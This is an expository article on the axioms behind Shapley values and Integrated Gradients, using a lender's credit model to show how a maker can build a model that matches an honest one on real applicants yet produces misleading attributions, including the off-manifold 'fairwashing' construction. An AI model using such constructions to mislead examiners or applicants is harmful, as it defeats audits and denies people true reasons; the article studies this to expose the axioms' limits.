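# Axioms for feature attribution and models built to mislead it

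## What a feature attribution claims, and what counts as an inert input

A feature attribution divides a single output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, giving each input a number. For example, a bank's model might turn two hundred facts about an applicant into one risk score, and the attribution would assign part of that score to missed payments, part to income, and part to the age of the oldest account. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions over the past decade (Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Two of the best known are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how a team should share its winnings, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the model along a straight line between two sets of input values.

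Supporters of both methods defend them with axioms, short conditions that any reasonable division of credit ought to meet. One axiom requires that an input the model never uses receive zero credit. Such axioms constrain the method but not the model, so someone who wants attributions to credit harmless inputs can leave the method unchanged and alter the model. That person might try to build a model whose attributions credit inputs that have no effect on any real case. Whether the axioms rule this out depends heavily on what "no effect" means.

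### A loan denial as a list of numbers

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns an applicant down to state its principal reasons. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab drew up in discussion with a group of banks, describes how lenders now derive those reasons from complex models. They often use a version of Shapley values for models made of decision trees, and tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks.

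In one of the framework's worked examples, an applicant has late card payments, a card balance above the credit limit, about $124,000 of unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy. Four separate measures of late payment receive 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Two measures of credit use receive 0.1 each, as do the unsecured debt and the bankruptcy. If the lender took the top four numbers, all four reasons in the letter would concern late card payments. The lender therefore adds up the numbers within each theme, which gives 0.7 for late payments, 0.2 for credit use and 0.1 for each of the other two, and the applicant receives four different reasons.

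The model is a function f, its inputs x1, …, xd are the features, and the applicant is one point x = (x1, …, xd). The figure of 0.7 measures part of the difference between this applicant's score and the scores of borrowers whom the lender had approved. The reference in such a comparison is called the baseline, and it can be a single input x′ or a distribution of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined an attribution of f(x) relative to x′ as a vector (a1, …, ad) in which ai is the contribution of feature i. They argued that people who blame an outcome on a cause already have the absence of that cause in mind, and that a model needs some input to stand for absence, such as an all-black picture for an image classifier. Most methods are also designed to satisfy completeness, the requirement that a1 + … + ad equal f(x) − f(x′).

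The choice of baseline can change every feature's attribution. Sarpong and Commey take the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes one half to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the input, so it receives 1 and the first receives 0. Both results are correct because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

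Shapley values treat features as members of a team and any subset S of them as a coalition. Calculating them also requires a value function v(S), which gives what the output is taken to be when only the features in S are present. In a real team game, v is part of the game's definition. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that with a machine-learning model, only the model, the data distribution and the input are given, so the analyst has to choose v.

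The simplest way to evaluate a model on a coalition S of features is to run it on a composite input. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) forms this input from the applicant's values for the features in S and a reference input's values for the rest. Other methods fill in the rest with random draws from the data. The paper's example is a firm that hires movers and records whether each applicant is male and whether they are a good lifter. Suppose we compare a male good lifter, (1, 1), with the reference (0, 0), and S contains only lifting. The composite input is then (0, 1), a good lifter who is not male, and the paper's table of probabilities gives such applicants zero probability.

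An input of that sort is off the data, meaning that the data distribution never, or almost never, produces it. Inputs that the distribution can produce are on the data. The model returns an output for both kinds because it is a function defined for any row of numbers.

### Three senses of "inert"

An inert feature has no causal effect on the model's output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use "causal" narrowly, treating an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and making no claim about causes outside the computer. In a credit-scoring model, for example, the address has an effect if overwriting the address field changes the score, whether or not moving house makes anyone a better borrower. In the paper's first example, two yes/no features always agree in the data and the model is f(x1, x2) = x1. The second feature predicts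 the output perfectly but is inert, because overwriting x2 while leaving x1 alone never changes the output.

Whether a feature is inert depends on which inputs we compare. A feature is *inert everywhere* if changing it alone never changes the output of f, so f could be rewritten without it. It is *inert on the data* if this holds whenever the inputs before and after the change are both on the data. It is *locally inert* at an input x if f doesn't depend on it within some small range around x. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the global and local notions this way, and also a weaker one, which requires only that the slope of f in that feature be zero at x. The function x² meets only this weakest condition at x = 0, because its slope there is zero but any step away from zero changes the output.

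A feature that is inert everywhere is also inert on the data, since the data are a subset of all inputs, and locally inert at every x. A feature that is inert on the data is locally inert at x if a small neighbourhood of x lies on the data. An example from Raskutti and colleagues shows why this condition is needed. Let x1 and x2 be equal in all the data, and let f = ½x1 + ½x2. No two inputs on the data differ only in x1, so x1 is vacuously inert on the data. But the slope of f in x1 is one half at every point, so x1 is not locally inert anywhere.

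None of these implications holds in reverse. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The feature is locally inert at x = 2, though applicants with x = 0 and x = 2 get different outputs. A feature can even be locally inert at every input in the data and still matter there, if the data form two separate clumps and the output changes in the gap between them.

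A feature can be inert on the data without being inert everywhere, and a hostile maker can exploit that gap. Raskutti and colleagues assume that the outcome is an exact function f of the features, that it varies smoothly enough with feature i, and that feature i still has a spread of possible values once the others are known. They prove that feature i then adds no statistical information about the outcome, given the other features, exactly when the slope of f in that feature is zero at almost every input that the data produce. This result doesn't limit f at any other input. It would do so everywhere only if the data covered every possible input, and no lender's records come close to that with dozens of correlated facts about each applicant.

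### Credit where none is due, and none where it is

An attribution can assign credit to an inert feature or no credit to an active one. American credit law forbids both errors. The reasons in a denial letter must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and, as FinRegLab explains, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. An applicant who receives a false reason may spend a year fixing something that never counted against her, and if she is never told the true reason, she cannot dispute an error in it.

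The omission occurs with the flat model above. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but a method that uses only the slope at x = 2, which is zero, gives the feature zero attribution. Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid this omission.

An attribution can also be zero because effects cancel. FinRegLab reports that in lenders' models, moderate credit use often goes with the lowest risk, while very low and very high use both go with more defaults. Suppose a heavy user and a baseline who barely uses credit have the same predicted risk and differ only in credit use. Completeness then forces the attribution for credit use to be zero, even though the model responds to credit use at nearly every level. The zero is correct for this comparison, but it is no evidence that the model ignores credit use. Raskutti and colleagues make the general point, for both Shapley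 values and Integrated Gradients, that a zero does not establish inertness even though the right kind of inertness guarantees a zero.

### Who controls what

Misleading attributions matter most where somebody gains from them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish four parties to a loan denial. The creator builds and uses the model, the decision subject applies for the loan, the explanation provider issues the attribution, and an examiner may investigate on the applicant's behalf. The creator and the explanation provider are usually the same party. Engineers debugging their own model have no reason to mislead themselves, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that a bank has no incentive to offer real insight into how it decided if it expects the applicant to contest the decision.

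The creator of an explanation can influence the result through several choices, including the method and the baseline. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation algorithms on the same person and the same model and got markedly different lists; one gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, while another ranked the ninth highest. In a toy dataset with two groups of people, they moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other by switching the reference data from one group to the whole population. Lenders can also choose their baseline. Official guidance describes two acceptable comparison groups, applicants at or just above the passing score and applicants as a whole, and accepts similar methods too. FinRegLab reports that many lenders use the borrowers they approved.

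A regulator could fix the method and the baseline in advance, but the maker would still choose f. A lender needs its model to predict defaults, which limits the outputs it can choose on the data. It can choose any outputs in regions away from the data, since no real applicant will ever have those inputs and expose a strange output. Yeh and colleagues note that the usual checks, of accuracy and of predictions on test data, may fail to detect a change made only in such regions.

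How much an examiner can find out depends on her access to the model. With the least access, she sees decisions about real people, for instance because rejected applicants have pooled their letters. With query access, she can submit any input values and see the output. With full access, she also has the code, the weights and the training data. Bordt and colleagues argue that attributions are redundant once the examiner can query the model, because she can then test the decisions directly, for discrimination or anything else, on data she chooses. This argument is persuasive for a well-equipped examiner, but it does little to help a rejected applicant who has a letter and no access to the model.

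### The majority example

A lender's model with three yes/no features shows the gap. Let x1 = 1 if the application form gives an address in a favoured district, x2 = 1 if the applicant has a savings account, and x3 = 1 if the credit file gives an address in a favoured district. Clerks send back every form whose address disagrees with the file, so x1 always equals x3 in the applications that reach the model. The four remaining combinations of feature values are equally likely.

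The honest model outputs x1, where 1 means approval. It is honest only in the sense that its formula matches what decides the loan; the rule itself may be unfair or illegal. The hostile model outputs the majority value of the three features. Its maker wants it to make the same decisions as the honest model, but wants feature attributions to give the savings account some of the credit for them.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | On the data? | Honest model | Hostile model |
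|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 1 |

The majority of three yes/no values is x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 − 2x1x2x3. When x3 = x1, the terms with x2 cancel and leave x1, so the models agree on every input in the data. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the hostile model's output by x1 + x3 − 2x1x3, which is 0 when the two addresses match and 1 when they differ. The savings account alone therefore determines the hostile model's output for all four input combinations that don't appear in the data.

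In the honest model, x2 and x3 are inert everywhere. In the hostile model, no feature is inert everywhere, but x2 is inert on the data. Two pairs of real applicants differ only in x2, and the outputs are equal within each pair. The features x1 and x3 also meet the definition, but only vacuously, because neither changes without the other in the data. Changing both flips the decision, so it makes sense to judge tied features as a pair. For yes/no features, the smallest possible step is a flip, so x2 is also locally inert at all four inputs in the data.

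An attribution that credits x2 in the hostile model would therefore be defensible as a description of f, because f uses x2 on half of its possible inputs. But it would be false as an explanation of why anyone got or did not get a loan.

A checker who sees only real decisions cannot tell the two models apart, however many applicants she collects, but if she can query the model, she needs only one row, either (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 0). With three features she could try all eight inputs, but with fifty yes/no features there are about a million billion. FinRegLab describes validating denial letters by changing the variables behind each stated reason in a direction that should lower the risk, then checking whether the score changes accordingly. She can sometimes do this without leaving the data. For example, if the refused applicant (0, 0, 0) is given a savings account, both models still refuse her,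 so a letter that listed the missing account as a reason would fail the test. Testing x1 alone requires the input (1, 0, 0), which the clerks would have sent back, and on that input the honest model outputs 1 and the hostile model outputs 0.

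## 1953 to 2017: the axioms behind Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, in doctoral work at Princeton. In a game with players N = {1, …, d}, each coalition S can earn an amount v(S), and the empty coalition earns nothing. Shapley wanted a rule φ that divides v(N) among the players of any such game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, notes that researchers have since applied it to economic and political models. Four axioms pin the rule down:

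- **Efficiency.** The shares φ1(v), …, φd(v) add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry.** If players i and j add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive equal shares.
- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- **Linearity.** If a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two games.

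Exactly one rule satisfies all four:

φi(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S without i.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i when the players arrive one at a time in random order. The second is the amount that i adds to S. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, therefore describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

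### Why only one rule works

The proof builds every game from simple ones. For a nonempty coalition T, the unanimity game uT assigns 1 to any coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to any other. Suppose φ satisfies the four axioms, and consider the game c·uT, where c is any number. A player outside T never changes a coalition's value, so the dummy axiom gives that player zero. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to c. Each member of T must therefore receive c/|T|.

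Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The weight cT is v(T) minus the weights of all smaller coalitions inside T, so the weights can be computed in order of coalition size. The weights of all the coalitions inside S then add up to v(S), so v = Σ cT·uT. By linearity, any rule that satisfies the axioms must give player i the sum of cT/|T| over all coalitions T that contain i, so there is at most one such rule.

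Shapley's formula is that rule, because it satisfies all four axioms. In any order of arrival, the amounts the players add sum to v(N), so their averages over all orders do too. A dummy's contributions are all zero, so its average is zero. The weights depend only on the size of S, so interchangeable players receive the same amount. The formula is also linear in v.

Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, gives an example in which three players divide 300. Player 1 can secure the whole sum with the help of either of the others, and no coalition without player 1 earns anything. The weights are 300 for {1, 2}, 300 for {1, 3} and −300 for {1, 2, 3}. Splitting each weight equally among its coalition's members gives player 1 150 + 150 − 100 = 200 and each of the others 150 − 100 = 50. Averaging over arrival orders also gives player 1 200, because player 1 adds 300 in the four of the six orders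 in which someone else comes first.

This proof applies linearity to unanimity games, which may be unrelated to the game v being explained. Someone explaining one model might object to assuming axioms about all the others. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely answers this objection. It proves that the axioms determine the value of v if they hold for v's own subgames, in which only some of the players count, and for sums and differences of those subgames.

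### From a team to a model

To treat a model f as a game, the analyst must choose a value function v. For baseline Shapley values, v(S) is the output of f when the features outside S take their values from a fixed baseline x′. For interventional Shapley values, v(S) is the average of that output over many reference inputs x′. The value of the empty coalition, v(∅), is then f(x′) or its average instead of zero. Efficiency therefore requires the attributions to sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is the completeness axiom.

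Shapley's theorem determines how to divide v among the features, but not which v to choose. Its dummy axiom concerns players who add nothing to any coalition, whereas a lender's examiner wants to know about features that f ignores. Linking the two requires a separate proof, which works only for some value functions.

Integrated Gradients descends from the same theory. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom has any special significance. Economists adopted the extension for sharing the cost of a project among participants who demand varying amounts of it. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the demands with feature values and the cost with a network's output:

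IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

As t increases, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with all features changing proportionally. The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature i.

The two methods can attribute the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x1 is the smaller of the two, so x1 receives the entire change of 1. With baseline Shapley values, the first feature to switch adds nothing and the second adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat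 subjective.

### What path methods share

Sundararajan and colleagues required completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and none of these mentions a straight line. Suppose instead that a point γ(t) travels from x′ to x along any reasonably smooth curve. Each small step changes f by a sum of terms, one per feature, and each term is the slope of f in that feature times the distance the feature moved. A path method credits each feature with the total of its own terms:

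ai = ∫ ∂f/∂xi (γ(t)) × γ′i(t) dt.

The terms add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method is complete. It is also linear and doesn't depend on the network's implementation, because gradients have both properties.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate how attributions still depend on the choice of path. For f = x1·x2 and a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside the unit square, feature 1 receives the area under the curve and feature 2 the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature one half, while the curve x2 = x1² gives them one third and two thirds, respectively. With d features, Baseline Shapley values average the attributions over d! paths, each of which follows the edges of the box between baseline and input, changing one feature at a time.

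### Two uniqueness claims and a proof that needed repair

The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods satisfy those four axioms, citing a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't transfer to feature attribution. It assumes that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A model's output may fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Friedman's theorem concludes that a method must be an average over monotone paths, on which no feature ever reverses direction.

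Without the restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. In the earlier example, f = x1·x2, a path could go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Feature 1 then receives −1 and feature 2 receives 2, which add up to the correct total of 1. No average over monotone paths could give feature 1 a negative attribution here, because raising it never lowers the output.

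Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no attribution may be negative if f never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the input. They proved that, for smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear part. The result also holds for networks with kinks wherever the method is defined and the paths almost never run along a kink. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths that may double back.

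The other claim was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method to preserve symmetry. Symmetry here means that two features receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas noticed that this condition does not apply when the values differ, so a method can follow the straight line where it applies and a different path elsewhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example in which feature i moves as x′i + (xi − x′i)·t^p with p = (xi − x′i)². For f = x1·x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), this path gives the features 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 each. A stronger symmetry axiom, which also covers unequal values, still didn't rule out every path except the straight line.

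Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. That is fair, but the reason for choosing it is then its simplicity rather than the symmetry axiom.

They also corrected the proof that Integrated Gradients is complete. The 2017 paper had assumed only that f is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets that condition and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the integral would be 0 instead of 1. Completeness follows if f has bounded steepness and has a gradient at almost every point on the line. Ordinary networks have bounded steepness on a bounded domain, but they may not have a gradient along the line. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink in f = max(x1, x2), where f has no gradient, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

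### What singles out the straight line

In the published version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove four theorems, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
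| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline, on very smooth models | A fixed division for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

*Affine scale invariance* requires that converting units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions. This closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found. If units don't matter, we can rescale each feature that differs from its baseline to run from 0 to 1 without changing the path's shape. The rescaled features all equal 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, so symmetry applies to every pair and requires them to move together, which makes the path a straight line.

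*Proportionality* applies to models that depend only on the sum of their inputs. If the baseline is zero, each feature's credit must be proportional to its value. This is sensible for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a model's features. *Symmetric monotonicity* compares features across models. If f is never steeper in feature i than g is in feature j, anywhere between baseline and input, then feature i may not receive more credit in f, per unit of change in the feature, than feature j receives in g. For networks with kinks, the theorem needs either the additional axiom of non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that uses small finite steps instead of slopes.

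The last row starts from simple products, such as f = x1¹⁰⁰·x2. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹. Baseline Shapley values split this equally between the two features, while Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101 because x1 supplies 100 of the 101 factors. Integrated Gradients is the only method that divides all such products in proportion to the number of factors each feature supplies, and whose attributions for a smooth model are the limit of its attributions for the model's polynomial approximations.

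Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and use the rarer axioms to identify the situations that suit Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. An examiner worried about inputs that don't affect the output doesn't have to settle that preference, because Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, and Shapley values, which average over switching orders, both satisfy the axioms that matter most to her.

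### What the axioms rule out

If feature i is inert everywhere, its slope ∂f/∂xi is zero at every point, so Integrated Gradients adds up zeros and the attribution is zero. The same holds for every other path.

For baseline Shapley values, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) come from two composite inputs that differ only in feature i, which has the applicant's value in one and the baseline's value in the other. Changing i alone never changes f's output, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and Shapley's formula becomes a weighted sum of zeros. For interventional Shapley values, the outputs are equal for each reference input x′, so their averages are equal too. The argument fails for conditional Shapley values because the value of feature i also affects which cases enter the average.

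The lender's honest model outputs x1, so the savings account x2 and the credit-file address x3 receive exactly zero attribution for every applicant, baseline and reference distribution.

Someone building a model to mislead can't change its attributions just by rewiring it, either. Shapley values use only the outputs of f, and Integrated Gradients uses only its gradients, which the outputs determine. If two networks have equal outputs on every possible input, all three methods give them equal attributions, even if their layers and weights differ.

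Linearity and the dummy axiom together imply a lemma stated by Lundstrom and colleagues, that feature i's attribution can depend only on the input, the baseline and the slope of the model f in feature i. Suppose that f and another model g have the same slope in feature i at every point. Then f − g doesn't vary with feature i, so the dummy axiom gives that feature zero in f − g, and by linearity its attributions in f and g are equal. A maker who wants a harmless feature to receive credit must therefore build a model whose output responds to that feature at some input. With Integrated Gradients or baseline Shapley values, the applicant and the baseline must also differ in the feature, because these methods give zero to any feature that has the same value in both.

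### What each axiom does alone

A method can satisfy most of the axioms and still be useless. All six rules in the table below are implementation-invariant because they depend only on the function f. Each of the first four breaks exactly one of the other axioms.

| Rule | Complete | Dummy | Linear | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split f(x) − f(x′) equally among all features | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
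| Split it equally among the features that f uses | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Switch the features in one fixed order | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Take the plain gradient at x | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| Baseline Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The equal split gives credit to features the model ignores. For the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), it assigns one third to each of the honest model's three features, although the model uses only one. An attribution can therefore add up to the correct total and still credit the wrong features.

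Splitting the credit equally among only the features that f uses solves that problem but does not account for how much each one matters. For f = 100x1 + x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both features receive 50.5, whereas linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom together require 100 and 1. Switching the features in a fixed order gives all the credit for x1·x2 to the last one switched. The plain gradient of x² at x = 1 is 2, but the output rises by only 1 between x = 0 and x = 1.

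Implementation invariance needs a different sort of counterexample, because a rule has to look inside the network to break it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation both work backwards through the layers, and where the gradient uses slopes they use ratios of finite changes. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks, in which ReLU(z) stands for the larger of z and 0:

- Network A: ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
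- Network B: ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The two networks are the same function, because the expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1), and Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second in both networks.

DeepLIFT gives the two networks different attributions. In network A, the expression in the outer brackets rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the features' contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, that expression rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT does not halve the contributions. Subtracting 1 inside the inner bracket cuts the first contribution from 3 to 2, so the features receive 2 and −1. Layer-wise relevance propagation also treats the two networks differently.

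Because of this failure, DeepLIFT can give nonzero attributions to features that never affect the output. A network that computes A minus B outputs 0 on every input, yet DeepLIFT gives its features attributions of −0.5 and 0.5. A maker could add that network to any model and shift the model's DeepLIFT attributions without changing any of its outputs, on or off the data. Adding it would not change the model's Integrated Gradients attributions or Shapley values.

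Two other backward rules, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, make the opposite error. When x1 is above 1, the output of network A falls steadily as x2 rises from 0 to x1 − 1. Both rules still give x2 zero attribution at every input, so an applicant who relied on them would not learn that x2 had counted against her.

### Axioms about every possible input

The dummy axiom applies to a feature only if changing it never changes the output anywhere in the model's domain, and implementation invariance applies to two models only if their outputs agree everywhere. Neither condition refers to the data distribution, and neither do completeness, linearity, symmetry or the axioms that single out the straight-line path. Interventional Shapley values draw their reference inputs from a distribution, but their composite inputs can still fall outside the data distribution.

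Sundararajan and colleagues raised this point against Shapley values in 2017. They noted that some combinations of input and baseline may be very different from anything seen in training, and speculated that this could cause artifacts in the attributions. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, is open to the same objection. The straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) passes through (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which can't describe a real applicant because an applicant either has a savings account or doesn't.

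Every feature in the lender's hostile model affects its output for some input, so the dummy axiom doesn't require the savings account to get zero attribution. The hostile model also differs from the honest model on two inputs outside the data, so implementation invariance doesn't require the two models to have equal attributions.

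## 2019 to 2020: models that agree on the data but receive different attributions

The lender's two models make the same decision about every real applicant. For an approved applicant with a favoured address and a savings account, (1, 1, 1), the output of both models rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0) to 1. For the honest model, f = x1, baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (1, 0, 0), attributing the whole increase to the address on the form.

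### A third of the credit for a savings account

Suppose we switch the hostile model's features one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's. The majority changes from 0 to 1 at the second switch, whatever the order. Each feature comes second in two of the six orders, so its baseline Shapley value is one third.

Integrated Gradients requires slopes, which a table of eight rows does not have. The formula x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 − 2x1x2x3 provides them by extending the table to inputs between 0 and 1. Its slope in x2 is x1 + x3 − 2x1x3. On the straight line from baseline to applicant, all three features equal t, so the slope is 2t − 2t², which averages 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The other two features also receive 1/3.

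The two methods agree here because the formula is multilinear, meaning that it never squares a feature. The game theorist Guillermo Owen read each xj in such a formula as the probability that player j joins the coalition, and proved that a player's Shapley value is the integral of the slope along the diagonal. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this theorem to compute attributions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree if and only if the model is a multilinear function plus functions of single features.

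If we apply the same arithmetic to a denial, comparing the refused applicant (0, 0, 0) with an approved one at (1, 1, 1), each feature receives −1/3. A letter based on those numbers would list her lack of a savings account as one of three equal reasons, although opening one would not have got her the loan.

None of this breaks an axiom:

| Axiom | The hostile model's attributions, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
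|---|---|
| Completeness | They add up to 1, the change in output. |
| Dummy | Every feature changes the output for some input, so none has to receive zero. |
| Symmetry | Swapping two features never changes the majority, so all three must receive equal credit. |
| Linearity | The savings account gets 1/2 from x1x2, 1/2 from x2x3 and −2/3 from −2x1x2x3. |
| Implementation invariance | The models differ on two rows, so their attributions may differ. |
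| Non-decreasing positivity | The output never falls as a feature rises, and no attribution is negative. |
| Affine scale invariance | Recoding "yes" and "no" as other numbers leaves the thirds unchanged. |
| Demand monotonicity | Raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises its attribution from 0 to 1/3. |

The last axiom comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the applicant's value of that feature must not lower its attribution. The paper proves that, under minor technical conditions, baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and the dummy axiom. Sun and Sundararajan also considered a stricter dummy axiom, which requires zero credit if the model ignores a feature throughout the box between baseline and input. That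 doesn't help either, because the box here contains all eight rows, including the four that no applicant can produce.

Any method that satisfies both symmetry and completeness must produce the misleading result, giving the savings account one third. To get a different answer for this model, an examiner would have to give up one of those axioms.

One third is also the most that baseline Shapley values can give the savings account, as long as outputs stay between 0 and 1. When x2 switches first or last, the rows before and after the switch both describe real applicants, so the output can't change. x2 switches second in the other two of the six orders, and in each of those the output can rise by at most 1.

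Integrated Gradients has no such ceiling. Consider the model

f = x1 + 6x1(1 − x1)x2.

The second term is zero whenever x1 is 0 or 1, so this model matches the honest one on all eight rows, including those that describe no real applicant. An examiner who queried every combination of yes and no would find nothing wrong. But along the straight line, the model's slope in x2 is 6t(1 − t), which averages 1, so Integrated Gradients gives the savings account all the credit and the address on the form none. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that for pictures, baseline Shapley values are likely to use less realistic inputs than Integrated Gradients, because they mix black pixels with real ones while the straight line passes through dimmer versions of the same picture. The reverse is true in the lender's example, where two of the six composite inputs that mix the applicant's values with the baseline's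 describe real applicants, but no point strictly between the two ends of the line does.

### Why directions off the data are free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general result for continuous features, which holds at every real input at once. Suppose that a model g has D features, but the data lie on a smooth surface with only d dimensions. Researchers commonly assume this of photographs, which have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways. Let h(x) be any target explanation, one number per feature. If the slopes of g are bounded, there is another model g̃ that equals g everywhere on the surface and whose gradient there satisfies

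(1/D) × Σ (∂g̃/∂xi − hi)² ≤ d/D.

The left side is the mean squared error between the gradient and the target. The theorem assumes that both are scaled so that each component lies between −½ and ½. If d = 10 and D = 1,000, the error is at most 0.01.

The proof is easiest to follow when the surface is flat. Choose coordinates so that the first d run along the data and the other D − d are zero on it, and define

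g̃(x) = g(x1, …, xd, 0, …, 0) + Σ hi(x1, …, xd) × xi, summed over i from d + 1 to D.

On the data, every xi in the sum is zero, so g̃ and g have equal outputs. But the slope of g̃ in each of those coordinates is hi, which matches the target. In the first d coordinates, g̃ has the same slopes as g, because the outputs on the data determine them. Each of these d slopes differs from its target by at most 1, so the squared errors add up to at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound. For a curved surface, Anders and colleagues build such a function on each small patch and blend the patches smoothly.

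Two models that agree on the data must therefore have the same slopes along it, but their slopes in all other directions can differ by any amount. Fitting a model to real cases does not determine those other slopes, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

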